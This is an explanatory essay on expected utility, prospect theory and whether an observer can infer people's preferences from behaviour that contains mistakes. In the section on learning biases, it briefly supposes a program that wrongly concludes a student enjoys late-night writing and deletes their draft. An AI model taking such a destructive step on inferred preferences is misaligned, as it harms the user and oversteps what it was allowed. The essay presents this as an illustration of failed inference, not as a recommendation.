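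The result holds even if a billionaire would accept the small bet. In another of Rabin's examples, a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever they have less than $350,000, but may accept it when they have more. Under expected utility, if they have $340,000, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

A person with a reasonable utility function for wealth would take nearly all favourable small bets. Under Bernoulli's formula, someone with $100,000 would risk losing $10 for an equal chance of winning $10.01.

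James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that Rabin's argument refutes expected utility only if outcomes are levels of total wealth. Suppose instead that outcomes are gains and losses, and that each dollar gained adds 1 to utility and each dollar lost subtracts 2. An even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 has an expected utility of ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 = −4.5, so the person turns it down. An even chance of losing $100 or winning $250 has an expected utility of ½ × 250 − ½ × 200 = 25, so they take it. Rabin's argument fails here because the person counts from zero again after each win, so winning $11 doesn't make the next $11 less valuable.

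The axioms don't mention wealth, so this is a legitimate way to apply the theory. Some economists object that it concedes the main point of prospect theory, which is that people judge outcomes from a starting point. It also makes choices depend heavily on what that starting point is. If this person is given $10 and then offered the original bet, they will turn it down. If they are instead offered a choice between $10 for certain and an even chance of $21 or nothing, they will take the gamble, since ½ × 21 is more than 10. The final amounts of money are the same either way. Anyone who uses the theory in this form has to say when a gift stops being a gain and becomes part of what a person already has.

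Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, tested the reply by combining Paraguayan villagers' choices between moderate gambles with survey data on their incomes. If the villagers had to spend their winnings at once, their choices implied an unremarkable level of caution, with an extra coin becoming a little under four times as valuable to someone whose spending was halved. But if they could save, as people can, the same choices implied that cutting their spending by 1% would make an extra coin more than 20,000 times as valuable. Nobody values money that way, so the villagers were presumably judging the gamble by itself, not as part of what they would have to live on.

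Giving up independence isn't enough to avoid Rabin's problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to a wide range of rival theories.

### Lotteries with unequal chances

In other experiments, researchers ask people for a lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount they would accept in its place. In one Zurich experiment, 179 people valued 25 lotteries with two prizes each. On average, they valued a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs at 15.16 francs, although its average payout is 19 francs (Einsiedler 2026, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*).

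Researchers usually assume here that the utility of money is some power of the amount. To match the answer of 15.16 francs, the power has to be about 0.19. But then an even chance of 20 francs would be worth only 47 centimes, which is absurd. Prospect theory can avoid this because it replaces the probability of the larger prize with a weight. If we use the values researchers estimated for most participants in a different Zurich experiment, a 95% chance gets a weight of 0.75 and an even chance gets 0.46. With these values, the two lotteries are worth about 14.60 and 8.50 francs. A 5% chance of 20 francs is worth about 3.30 francs, more than three times its average payout.

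A theory that can distort probabilities like this might fit any set of answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) tested this in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* They first calculated how well each theory fits people's actual answers. Predicting that everyone values a lottery at its average payout gave a mean squared error of 98.32. The best possible prediction, the average answer to each lottery, gave 61.87, and prospect theory gave 63.75. Prospect theory therefore achieved (98.32 − 63.75) ÷ (98.32 − 61.87) = 95% of the possible improvement, a figure they call its *completeness*.

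They then generated 100 random sets of answers, constrained only to lie between the two prizes and respect stochastic dominance. A theory's *restrictiveness* is its average error on these random sets, relative to the error from predicting the average payout. A theory with a restrictiveness of 0 can fit any permitted answers perfectly, and one with a restrictiveness of 1 does no better than predicting the average payout.

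| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a power formula | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, weights only | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, simpler weights and a power formula | 2 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Prospect theory, full version | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |

The full version of prospect theory achieved 95% of the possible improvement on real answers, but it also achieved 71% on random answers, so the 95% is much less impressive than it first looks. Expected utility achieved 18% on real answers and 19% on random ones, so with this formula it captured nothing distinctive about how people value lotteries. The version of prospect theory with weights only seems to offer the best trade-off, since adding a curved utility function raises completeness by 4 points but makes the model much less restrictive.

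These figures come from an early draft. In the published version, Fudenberg and colleagues define restrictiveness slightly differently and add a theory of disappointment, similar to the explanation of the Allais choices in the last section. That theory was more restrictive than prospect theory but only 27% complete. They also show why Selten's measure isn't enough for theories like these. Suppose two theories each exactly fit half of all possible pairs of answers. One requires the second answer to be higher than the first. The other allows the pairs that fall on every second square of a fine chequerboard, so any pair is very close to one it allows. Selten's measure treats the two theories alike, but the first has a restrictiveness of 0.30 and the second 0.02.

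Expected utility does poorly partly because of the power formula. If the utility function could have any shape, it would fit any answers about lotteries between 0 and 20 francs, as long as people valued better chances more highly. For example, we would set the utility of 15.16 francs at 0.95. Only lotteries with other prizes could then contradict it. So the 18% is evidence against expected utility as economists commonly use it, with one formula for the average person, but not against every utility function for money.

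Einsiedler points out that researchers already have a good idea of what prospect theory's adjustable numbers should be. If we draw each theory's numbers at random from the range that earlier studies found plausible, instead of fitting them to the Zurich answers, prospect theory keeps 66% of its completeness, expected utility keeps 85%, and the disappointment theory keeps only 3%. The plausible ranges also rule out most of the behaviour that the formulas allow. When limited to these ranges, prospect theory is as restrictive as the disappointment theory and predicts far better. This makes its success more convincing, although a small part of the earlier evidence comes from the Zurich data.

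### Do people violate independence, or just make errors?

Other experiments test independence directly rather than comparing whole theories, often by looking for the *common ratio effect*. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure amount. When both chances were divided by four, giving a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, only 35% chose the 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, both choices depend on whether the utility of 3,000 is more than 80% of the utility of 4,000, so nobody who maximises expected utility should switch.

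Researchers have reproduced this effect many times, but they reproduce the original Allais choices less reliably. Those choices are most common when the prizes are huge and imaginary and the middle prize is close to the top one, and some versions of the experiment produce the opposite pattern.

But people can also switch by mistake. Suppose their preferences fit expected utility, but they choose less reliably when the options are close in expected utility, following the rule that linked the student's choices to the advantage of studying. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If 80% of people with the same tastes choose the sure 3,000 in the first pair, only 59% will choose the chance of 3,000 in the second, even though nobody's preferences violate independence.

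If tastes differ, even the majority choice can reverse. Suppose 60% of people moderately prefer the sure amount and 40% very strongly prefer the gamble. The share choosing the smaller prize can then fall from 59% to 44%. But this error rule can't explain Kahneman and Tversky's result, because no mixture of tastes would take the share from 80% to below 56%. Errors may follow some other rule.

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people for valuations instead of choices. For example, a person might say which sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and which prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, the two answers are the same. Errors will make them differ, but the errors cancel on average if people err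 upwards as often as downwards. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic common ratio preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) dispute this. They argue that tests based on valuations are themselves biased, and propose a stricter test based on pairs of choices, which they prove gives the right answer under the standard models of error. When they applied it to existing experiments, they still found a widespread common ratio effect. Response times also help to separate errors from clear preferences, because people take longer over close decisions. By this measure, some people's clear preferences do violate independence.

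So some people probably do have preferences that violate independence, but fewer than the share who switch in an experiment suggests. The violations also don't follow the pattern that rival theories predict. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) varied the prizes and probabilities widely and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains. They propose a new theory in which people are drawn to a lottery's "upside potential".

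### Is it about risk at all?

People may value lotteries strangely because lotteries are hard to think about. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with riskless "mirrors" of lotteries. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is a certain payment of 10% of $25, or $2.50, described in a way that makes it about as hard to work out as the lottery. Because the payment is certain, anyone who values it at more or less than $2.50 has made a mistake.

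Across five experiments, people valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. Even with mirrors, they overvalued what looked like small chances and undervalued what looked like large ones, though no chance was involved. They also seemed averse to losses when they couldn't lose. Those who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors also showed them most strongly with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from difficulty with complicated descriptions, and not from attitudes to risk.

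Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025, and Simonsohn described their criticism on the blog Data Colada. Three quarters of the participants made errors on questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. These participants also violated stochastic dominance five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues argue that the experiment confused these participants and they answered almost at random, which would make mirrors and lotteries look alike. The typical participant in the remaining quarter valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

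Oprea replied that even in that quarter, the *average* valuation of the mirrors shows the same mistakes. Both descriptions can be true. If six people value a mirror at the correct $2.50 and four value it at $5, the median is $2.50 but the average is $3.50. So the dispute is partly about whether to describe the typical person or the whole group. The critics seem right that the near-perfect match between lotteries and mirrors comes in large part from people who misunderstood the task. But those who did understand it still tended to err in the direction prospect theory predicts, which confusion about the instructions doesn't easily explain.

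In a shorter response, Oprea adds that the experiments cast doubt on prospect theory as a description of people's preferences, but don't reject it as a description of what people do. Someone might pay $3.50 for a 10% chance of $25 because they enjoy the hope of winning, or because they misjudged what the ticket is worth.

A person could also misjudge the mirror and still have a real taste for long shots. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying mistaken choices between risky options: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly wrong, as Oprea did with mirrors. The three methods identified different choices as mistakes and led to conflicting conclusions about people's real attitudes to risk.

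## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes?

Someone who pays $3.50 for a 10% chance of $25 may enjoy long shots, or may be bad at percentages. To find out which, an observer has to use the same behaviour to infer both what the person wants and what mistakes they make. Random errors would cancel out over many choices, but many errors push in the same direction every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If we assume that people usually do what they want, we will predict this person's next cigarette very well but wrongly conclude that they don't want to quit.

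Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a mathematical problem. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, meaning an action for every situation. It contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if the planner, given that reward function, returns the policy the person actually follows.

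### Three explanations of one smoker

Suppose a smoker always smokes after lunch at work and never after dinner at home. Let R be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the smoker does in each situation and 0 to the alternative, like the one Shah wrote down for a rock.

| Reward function | After lunch: smoke / don't | After dinner: smoke / don't | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Rational: takes the action with the highest reward |
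| −R | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Empty | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Indifferent: smokes after lunch and not after dinner, whatever the reward |

All three pairs produce the same behaviour. The smoker gets what they want every time under the first pair, gets the worst result every time under the second, and doesn't care about the result under the third. The behaviour also fits a fourth explanation, which most people would prefer: the smoker wants to quit, manages it at home, and gives in when colleagues light up. A friend who wanted to help would offer a cigarette after lunch if the first explanation were right, and hide the packet if the second or fourth were.

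Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward and always return the observed policy. They call this a *no-free-lunch* result, after theorems showing that no method of search or learning works well without assumptions about the problem. They also compare it to David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what ought to be the case.

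Because of this ambiguity, anyone who acts on the answer may choose badly. Suppose an assistant must take one of two actions for somebody, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to that person. If the assistant picks one, that action may be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case average loss to 1, and no method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to long sequences of actions. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it could.

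### Does the simplest explanation win?

An anti-rational smoker is a strange idea, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that favoring simple explanations doesn't rule it out. They measure the simplicity of an explanation, which pairs a set of preferences with a way of choosing, by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Suppose the shortest pair that fits the smoker takes a million characters. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the smoker's behaviour. A second short instruction turns that program into any of the three pairs in the table, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the smoker does. If the added instructions come to 200 characters, each of the three pairs takes at most 1,000,200, so all three are almost as short as the shortest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few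 characters, so for every pair that fits, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

The theorem assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Ordinary languages meet this assumption, though one could invent a language in which the right pair was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the right pair is *longer* than the three in the table, partly because it would have to record how strongly each bias affects the person in each situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. This seems a fair reason to expect a long program, but the smoker's behaviour includes such oddities too, so any program that reproduces it has to account for them. If the conjecture is false,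 the right pair may be as short as the others, in which case we still couldn't use simplicity to tell a person's wishes from their opposites.

Physicists can live with two theories that make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory. But two accounts of a person can predict the same behaviour and imply opposite advice. One commenter on the post considers someone who drinks coffee every morning but, on reflection, doesn't want to. This behaviour is consistent with the coffee being a mistake. By similar reasoning, the behaviour of people who have never tried heroin is consistent with their making a mistake, since they would want it once they had tried it.

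### Why more observations don't help

Cancelling an exam could separate a student who enjoys studying from one who studies to pass, but only because both students were pursuing their own rewards. The student who studied to pass valued studying at −2 and passing at 5, counted later rewards at 80% of their value, and would stop without an exam. Suppose another student has the opposite rewards and always takes the worst option. With an exam, studying is worth 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 and not studying is worth 0. Studying is the worse option, so this student studies too. Without an exam, studying is worth 2, so not studying is worse and they stop. The two students will behave alike in every situation anyone can set up.

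Armstrong and Mindermann generalize the point by assuming the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise. Observing more actions would then add no information.

This can happen even when a person acts sensibly. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player has a very strong hand and will lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites, but in both cases she acts sensibly given what she believes. We could watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but we would have to assume that she then does what she wants. Armstrong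 and Mindermann suggest that the steps in her decision might show which reward she wants, if we could be sure which steps were about the cards and which were about Bob.

### Impatience in economics

Economists found a similar problem even without assuming that people make mistakes. A person who neglects the future may be impatient, or may not care much about what it will bring. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices over time don't determine a person's utilities. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an observer must first fix the discount factor, the statistical distribution of the hidden influences on choice, and the utility of one reference option now and later. Exactly one set of utilities for the other options then fits the data. If the observer fixes these things differently, another set fits equally well.

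Suppose we infer from a student's choices that studying has an advantage of 2 over not studying, and we assume that passing is worth 5 and not studying is worth 0. If the discount factor is 0.8, studying in itself must be worth −2. If it is 0.5, studying must be worth −0.5. If it is 0, the student ignores the future and must enjoy studying, which is worth 2 in itself. Charles Manski had already proved that any choices a far-sighted person might make also fit someone who ignores the future.

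Impatience begins to look like a mistake when it makes people reverse their decisions. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Economists often describe this as *present bias*, in which people multiply the value of anything that isn't immediate by an extra factor b, on top of ordinary discounting. If b is 0.4 and the ordinary factor is 0.99 a day, two apples tomorrow are worth 2 × 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.79, less than one apple now. When both options are a year or more away, the 0.4 applies to both, so two apples are still worth more than one.

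Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that every combination of present bias and ordinary discount factor can fit the data, given the right utilities. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming that certain differences in a person's circumstances affect their future but not their present enjoyment. For people without present bias, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that one such assumption leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, sometimes more than one. With present bias, Abbring and colleagues find that the data usually give a good estimate of the product of the two factors but a poor one of each separately. They suggest looking instead at people who restrict their own future choices, for example by locking their savings away, though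 this works only for people who foresee their own weakness. Even with a perfect estimate of b, we wouldn't know whether taking the one apple today was a mistake.

### Assuming a particular kind of error

People still judge all the time whether others have made a mistake, and they often agree. The no-free-lunch result applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions* that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Attempts to separate preferences from errors differ mainly in which assumptions they make.

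Evans and colleagues decide in advance which errors are possible. People in their model can have false beliefs, and an outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its utility, where k measures impatience. Suppose a diner with k equal to 1 is walking to a vegetarian café, which has a utility of 20, and will pass a donut shop, which has a utility of 10. At the start the shop is three steps away and the café five, so the donuts count for 10/4 = 2.5 and the café for 20/6 = 3.3, and the diner heads for the café. At the shop door the donuts count for 10 and the café, now two steps away, for 20/3 = 6.7, so the diner goes in. Another diner, who foresees this, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

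The researchers gave their program data on three trips by one diner, who got donuts twice and went to the café once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the diner preferred the café, whereas a model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. In a separate test, 120 people first saw the diner go to the café on other days, then judged similar trips. They also rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

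This is a sensible reading, but it depends on treating the utilities before discounting as the real preferences. Someone could instead hold that people find out what they really want when the food is in front of them. That person could use the same equations, make the same predictions, and conclude that the diner prefers donuts and makes unrealistic plans.

The list of possible errors may also be wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that accounts only for impatience as an error might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

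If the observer knows what error a person makes, the error can help them infer the person's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would walk away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they valued more, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who must trade off two kinds of mistake, such as treating a healthy patient and missing a sick one. If every patient is obviously sick or healthy, doctors with very different priorities act alike. A doctor who treats at a 20% chance of illness but not at 10% reveals that they consider missing a sick patient between four and nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. The study proves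 that, under certain conditions, enough uncertain decisions can identify a person's exact trade-off even if they don't decide optimally.

### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn the planner itself. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, but this doesn't exclude the anti-rational planner, so they needed a further assumption. In one version, they gave the program the person's preferences for some of the tasks. In the other, the program started with a rational planner and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

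They tested both on simulated people who moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted, with or without random noise. The score is the share of the maximum reward that someone would get by acting on the program's conclusions.

| What the program assumed about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fully rational | 67.0% |
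| Rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned, with the rewards known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the no-free-lunch result in practice. That version predicted behaviour in new grids best, getting 72% of a rational agent's actions right, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. Although it described the simulated people's behaviour very well, it recovered almost nothing about what they wanted.

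When the simulated person was fully rational, the learned planners scored about 87%, while an exact model of rational planning scored 98.1%. But the exact model scored only 8.7% when a rational person's choices included noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that programs will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data. They tested only simulated people, whose biases probably vary less from task to task than those of real people.

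Recent work still needs assumptions, but different ones. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, however poor, which requires examples where the rewards are already known. It also notes that the usual assumption of random noise leads to the right answer, given unlimited data, only if people take the best action more often than any other, which the smoker who wants to quit does not. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still learning how to get what they want. They assume that the person's performance approaches the best possible over time, or that better actions eventually become more likely than worse ones. They prove that some methods can then recover the rewards with guaranteed accuracy, but that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Their assumption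 rules out the anti-rational planner, since a person with the opposite rewards would be getting worse. Rawat and Rust report that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of imperfect decision-makers, or on whether poor choices come from an inability to find the best option or from false beliefs.

### Respecting choices, or asking people

Economists who want to know what is good for people have tried to avoid the question of hidden preferences. In Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), one option counts as better for a person than another if, roughly, they never choose the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions, this ranking never goes in a circle and never contradicts a person's consistent choices.

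An example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in Collins (2018), *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, shows how Bernheim and Rangel's approach works. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap "Bronze" health plan, and she is happy to keep it. She would have been just as willing to keep the expensive "Gold" plan if her employer had enrolled her in that. Suppose she never takes the "Silver" plan when either of the others is available. Then Bronze and Gold are both better for her than Silver, but the approach can't rank Bronze and Gold against each other.

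An economist can draw more conclusions by marking some choices as unreliable and leaving them out. If Mary kept Gold only because she misread the form, then Bronze is better for her. But this again requires someone to decide what counts as a mistake, and Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues found that three reasonable ways of deciding led to conflicting conclusions. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends the approach because it needs no untestable assumptions about people's underlying aims. But the approach does assume that people's choices generally serve their interests, so it would rank the anti-rational smoker's options exactly backwards.

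We could also ask the smoker, but the answer is also behaviour, and a planner that turned wishes into the opposite actions might also turn them into the opposite words. The observer therefore has to assume that people mostly try to say what they want. If we accept this very modest assumption, "I wish I could stop" is good evidence against R. Asking helps less with finer questions, even leaving aside how accurate the answers are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which Allais choices were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

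### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Most of these methods assume that people have real preferences, which errors distort when they act. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden challenged this assumption in 2016, and Sugden summarised their argument in a debate with Sunstein that Collins quotes at length. Economists who propose to correct people's mistakes usually appeal to *latent preferences*, the consistent preferences that a person would reveal if fully informed and free of psychological error. Sugden argues that psychology gives no reason to think that people's choices come from such preferences combined with biases.

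Another of Sunstein's examples is central to the debate. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but refuses if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. The facts about the operation are the same in both cases, so if one decision is a mistake, it is hard to say which.

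Sunstein accepts that Thomas had no preference until the doctor's advice created one. But he thinks Thomas will consider himself better off whichever way he decides, so people's own judgements still limit what an adviser may do to them. Those judgements don't settle which advice to give, so somebody has to ask directly what would be good for Thomas. Sugden replies that Thomas's satisfaction may not last, because shortly before the operation he might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on how someone presents the options, we can't use it to decide how to present them.

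Bernheim and Rangel could accept all this, because their method doesn't require latent preferences. They would say that neither decision is better for Thomas than the other. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help the doctor.

Sugden's argument is convincing about Thomas, but it doesn't show that every mistake is like this. Evans and colleagues also consider a diner who may be walking to a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. We can test whether this is a mistake by telling the diner that the shop is closed and seeing whether they turn round. We don't need to imagine a perfectly consistent person inside them. The smoker might be like the diner or like Thomas. The cigarettes look like a mistake if the smoker wants to quit whenever they think about it, whoever they are with. But if they want to quit at the doctor's and carry on at lunch, there may be no further fact about which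 they really want.

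## Could anyone write down a utility function over states of the world?

Other people have to infer what a smoker wants from what the smoker does and says. Nobody would need to infer it if the smoker wrote down a utility for every possible state of the world. But even a smoker who was sure of their preferences would find this hard, because there are so many states.

Suppose we describe the world with only twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the smoker has quit, whether they have a job and whether their sister lives nearby. Each feature doubles the number of possible states, so twenty features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. Someone who valued one state every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 364 days to value them all. With thirty features, which would still describe a life very crudely, they would need about a thousand years.

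If each feature contributes separately, 20 weights are enough. Quitting might be worth 5 and having a job 8, and the utility of a state is the sum of the weights of the features it has. If pairs of features can also affect each other's value, we need another number for each of the 190 pairs, for a total of 210. Groups of three would add 1,140 more. If every combination can have its own effect, we again need more than a million numbers.

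Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explained in a 1976 textbook that giving each feature a separate weight works only if a person's ranking of lotteries depends on the chance of getting each feature and not on which features come together. Many everyday preferences break this condition. Suppose some parents can choose between two lotteries. The first gives them an even chance of getting both concert tickets and a babysitter or getting neither. The second gives them an even chance of getting only the tickets or only the babysitter. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of tickets and a 50% chance of a babysitter, so separate weights give them the same expected utility. Most parents would prefer the first, because tickets are little use without a babysitter.

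Keeney and Raiffa also describe a weaker condition, *utility independence*. If we hold some of the features fixed, the person's ranking of lotteries over the others must not depend on how we fixed them. If this is true for every way of dividing up the features, the 20 weights and one extra number, k, are enough. Two features with weights v and w are then worth v + w + kvw together. If the tickets alone are worth 1, the babysitter alone 2 and both together 10, k is 3.5. But k has to be the same for every pair. Concert tickets and theatre tickets for the same evening are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, which requires a negative k, so the parents need a separate number for each pair.

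Even 210 numbers may be too few. Suppose tickets, a babysitter and an evening off work are worth 10 together, but any one or two of them alone are worth nothing. The weights and pair numbers for these features must then all be 0, so the formula gives 0 for all three together instead of 10. These formulas work best when somebody has already reduced a decision to a few measures. In their book, Keeney and Raiffa apply one to plans for Mexico City's airport, using six measures that include cost, noise and safety.

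### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage, whose theorem requires preferences over every possible act, was aware of the problem. Savage (1972) writes in *Foundations of Statistics* that to follow the proverb "look before you leap" to the letter, a person would have to compare every possible policy for the rest of their life and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice, people isolate a simple problem and apply the proverb only within it. Savage calls the simple problem a *small world* and the full description the *grand world*.

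In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping the $1,000 that either car would cost. These three outcomes in the small world are gambles in the grand world, though the choice seems to involve no uncertainty. The convertible is fragile, and mainly worth having if Jones can take a long holiday somewhere warm. He would also regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money.

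Jones's ranking may change as he describes the outcomes in more detail. Suppose he first values the convertible at 10, the sedan at 8 and the money at 7. Then he considers the holiday, which has a 30% chance. The convertible is worth 14 with the holiday and 5 without it, or 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.7 on average, so the sedan is now better. Next he considers a 20% chance of illness, which would take 6 off the value of either car. That lowers the sedan to 6.8, so he should keep the money.

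Expected utility itself doesn't cause these reversals. If Jones had valued the convertible at 7.7 from the start, thinking about the holiday would have changed nothing. But he had to think about the holiday to know that 7.7 was the right number, and a small world is meant to save him that kind of work. Savage has no general rule for choosing a good small world, and suspects that the choice may be a matter of judgement and experience.

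More detailed outcomes also make Savage's theorem harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of buying lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on hot days, so the outcomes must mention the weather, as in "lemonade in hot weather". But this creates more impossible acts that the person must rank, such as one that gives "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. With two drinks and two kinds of weather, there are 16 ways of assigning outcomes to states, and only 4 of them are possible. With ten kinds of weather, there are more than ten trillion, and only 1,024 are possible.

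In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) concludes that people construct their small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. On this view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy, which compares someone's decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and sometimes a different argument is more convincing. That seems a fair description of Jones's calculation, which is persuasive only if holidays and illness are the main things he has to worry about.

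### Snapshots and histories

A list of features that describes the world at a single moment leaves out how the world came to be that way. Suppose Anna promised a dying friend that she would plant an oak on a certain hill. Years later, there is an oak on the hill and Anna remembers planting it. In one version she did plant it, and in the other she forgot to and a squirrel buried the acorn. The two worlds may now be alike in every way that anybody could notice, but Anna kept her promise in only one of them. Some microscopic trace may still distinguish them, but Anna doesn't care about the trace.

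Some people would restrict the list further, to a person's own experiences. They argue that all our decisions depend on what is in our minds, so we can only choose between future states of mind. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, replies that this confuses the mind doing the choosing with the minds it imagines. People imagine the future in their own heads, but they can imagine and care about other people's lives as well as their own pleasure.

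A reader of de Blanc's post suggested a test. Your best friend is dying, and you have two pills. One will cure your friend, but you will believe for the rest of your life that they died. The other will let your friend die, but you will have convincing hallucinations of pleasant conversations with them. People who choose the cure care about something besides their own experiences.

We could include Anna's promise by valuing whole histories instead of moments. But histories also include everything else that happens, which is how Shah found a utility function for a rock. The list of histories would also be enormous. A world with twenty yes-or-no features has 2²⁰⁰ possible histories over ten successive moments, a number with 61 digits.

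A compromise is to add to the snapshot only the facts about the past that the person cares about. "Anna kept her promise" becomes a twenty-first feature, which only doubles the number of states. This works well for a few promises, but Anna has to know in advance which parts of the past matter to her.

### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objects to starting from complete descriptions of the world. He criticises the view that a world is a physical configuration of the universe, that utility is a function of such worlds, and that a computer could calculate that function as accurately as we like. On this view, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in a list of particle positions.

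The third part also rules out some very simple preferences. Suppose your utility is 10 if you press a button on at least one day, and −10 if you never press it. A program could search through a complete description of the future for a day when you press the button. If you never press it, the program will search for ever, because no finite number of days without a press shows that you never will. So no program can calculate this utility function.

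Demski prefers a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, and for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem. It assigns values to propositions, such as "Jones buys the convertible" or "it rains on Sunday". The value, or desirability, of a proposition p is the average value of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

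Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁ given p) + Des(p₂)·P(p₂ given p) + …

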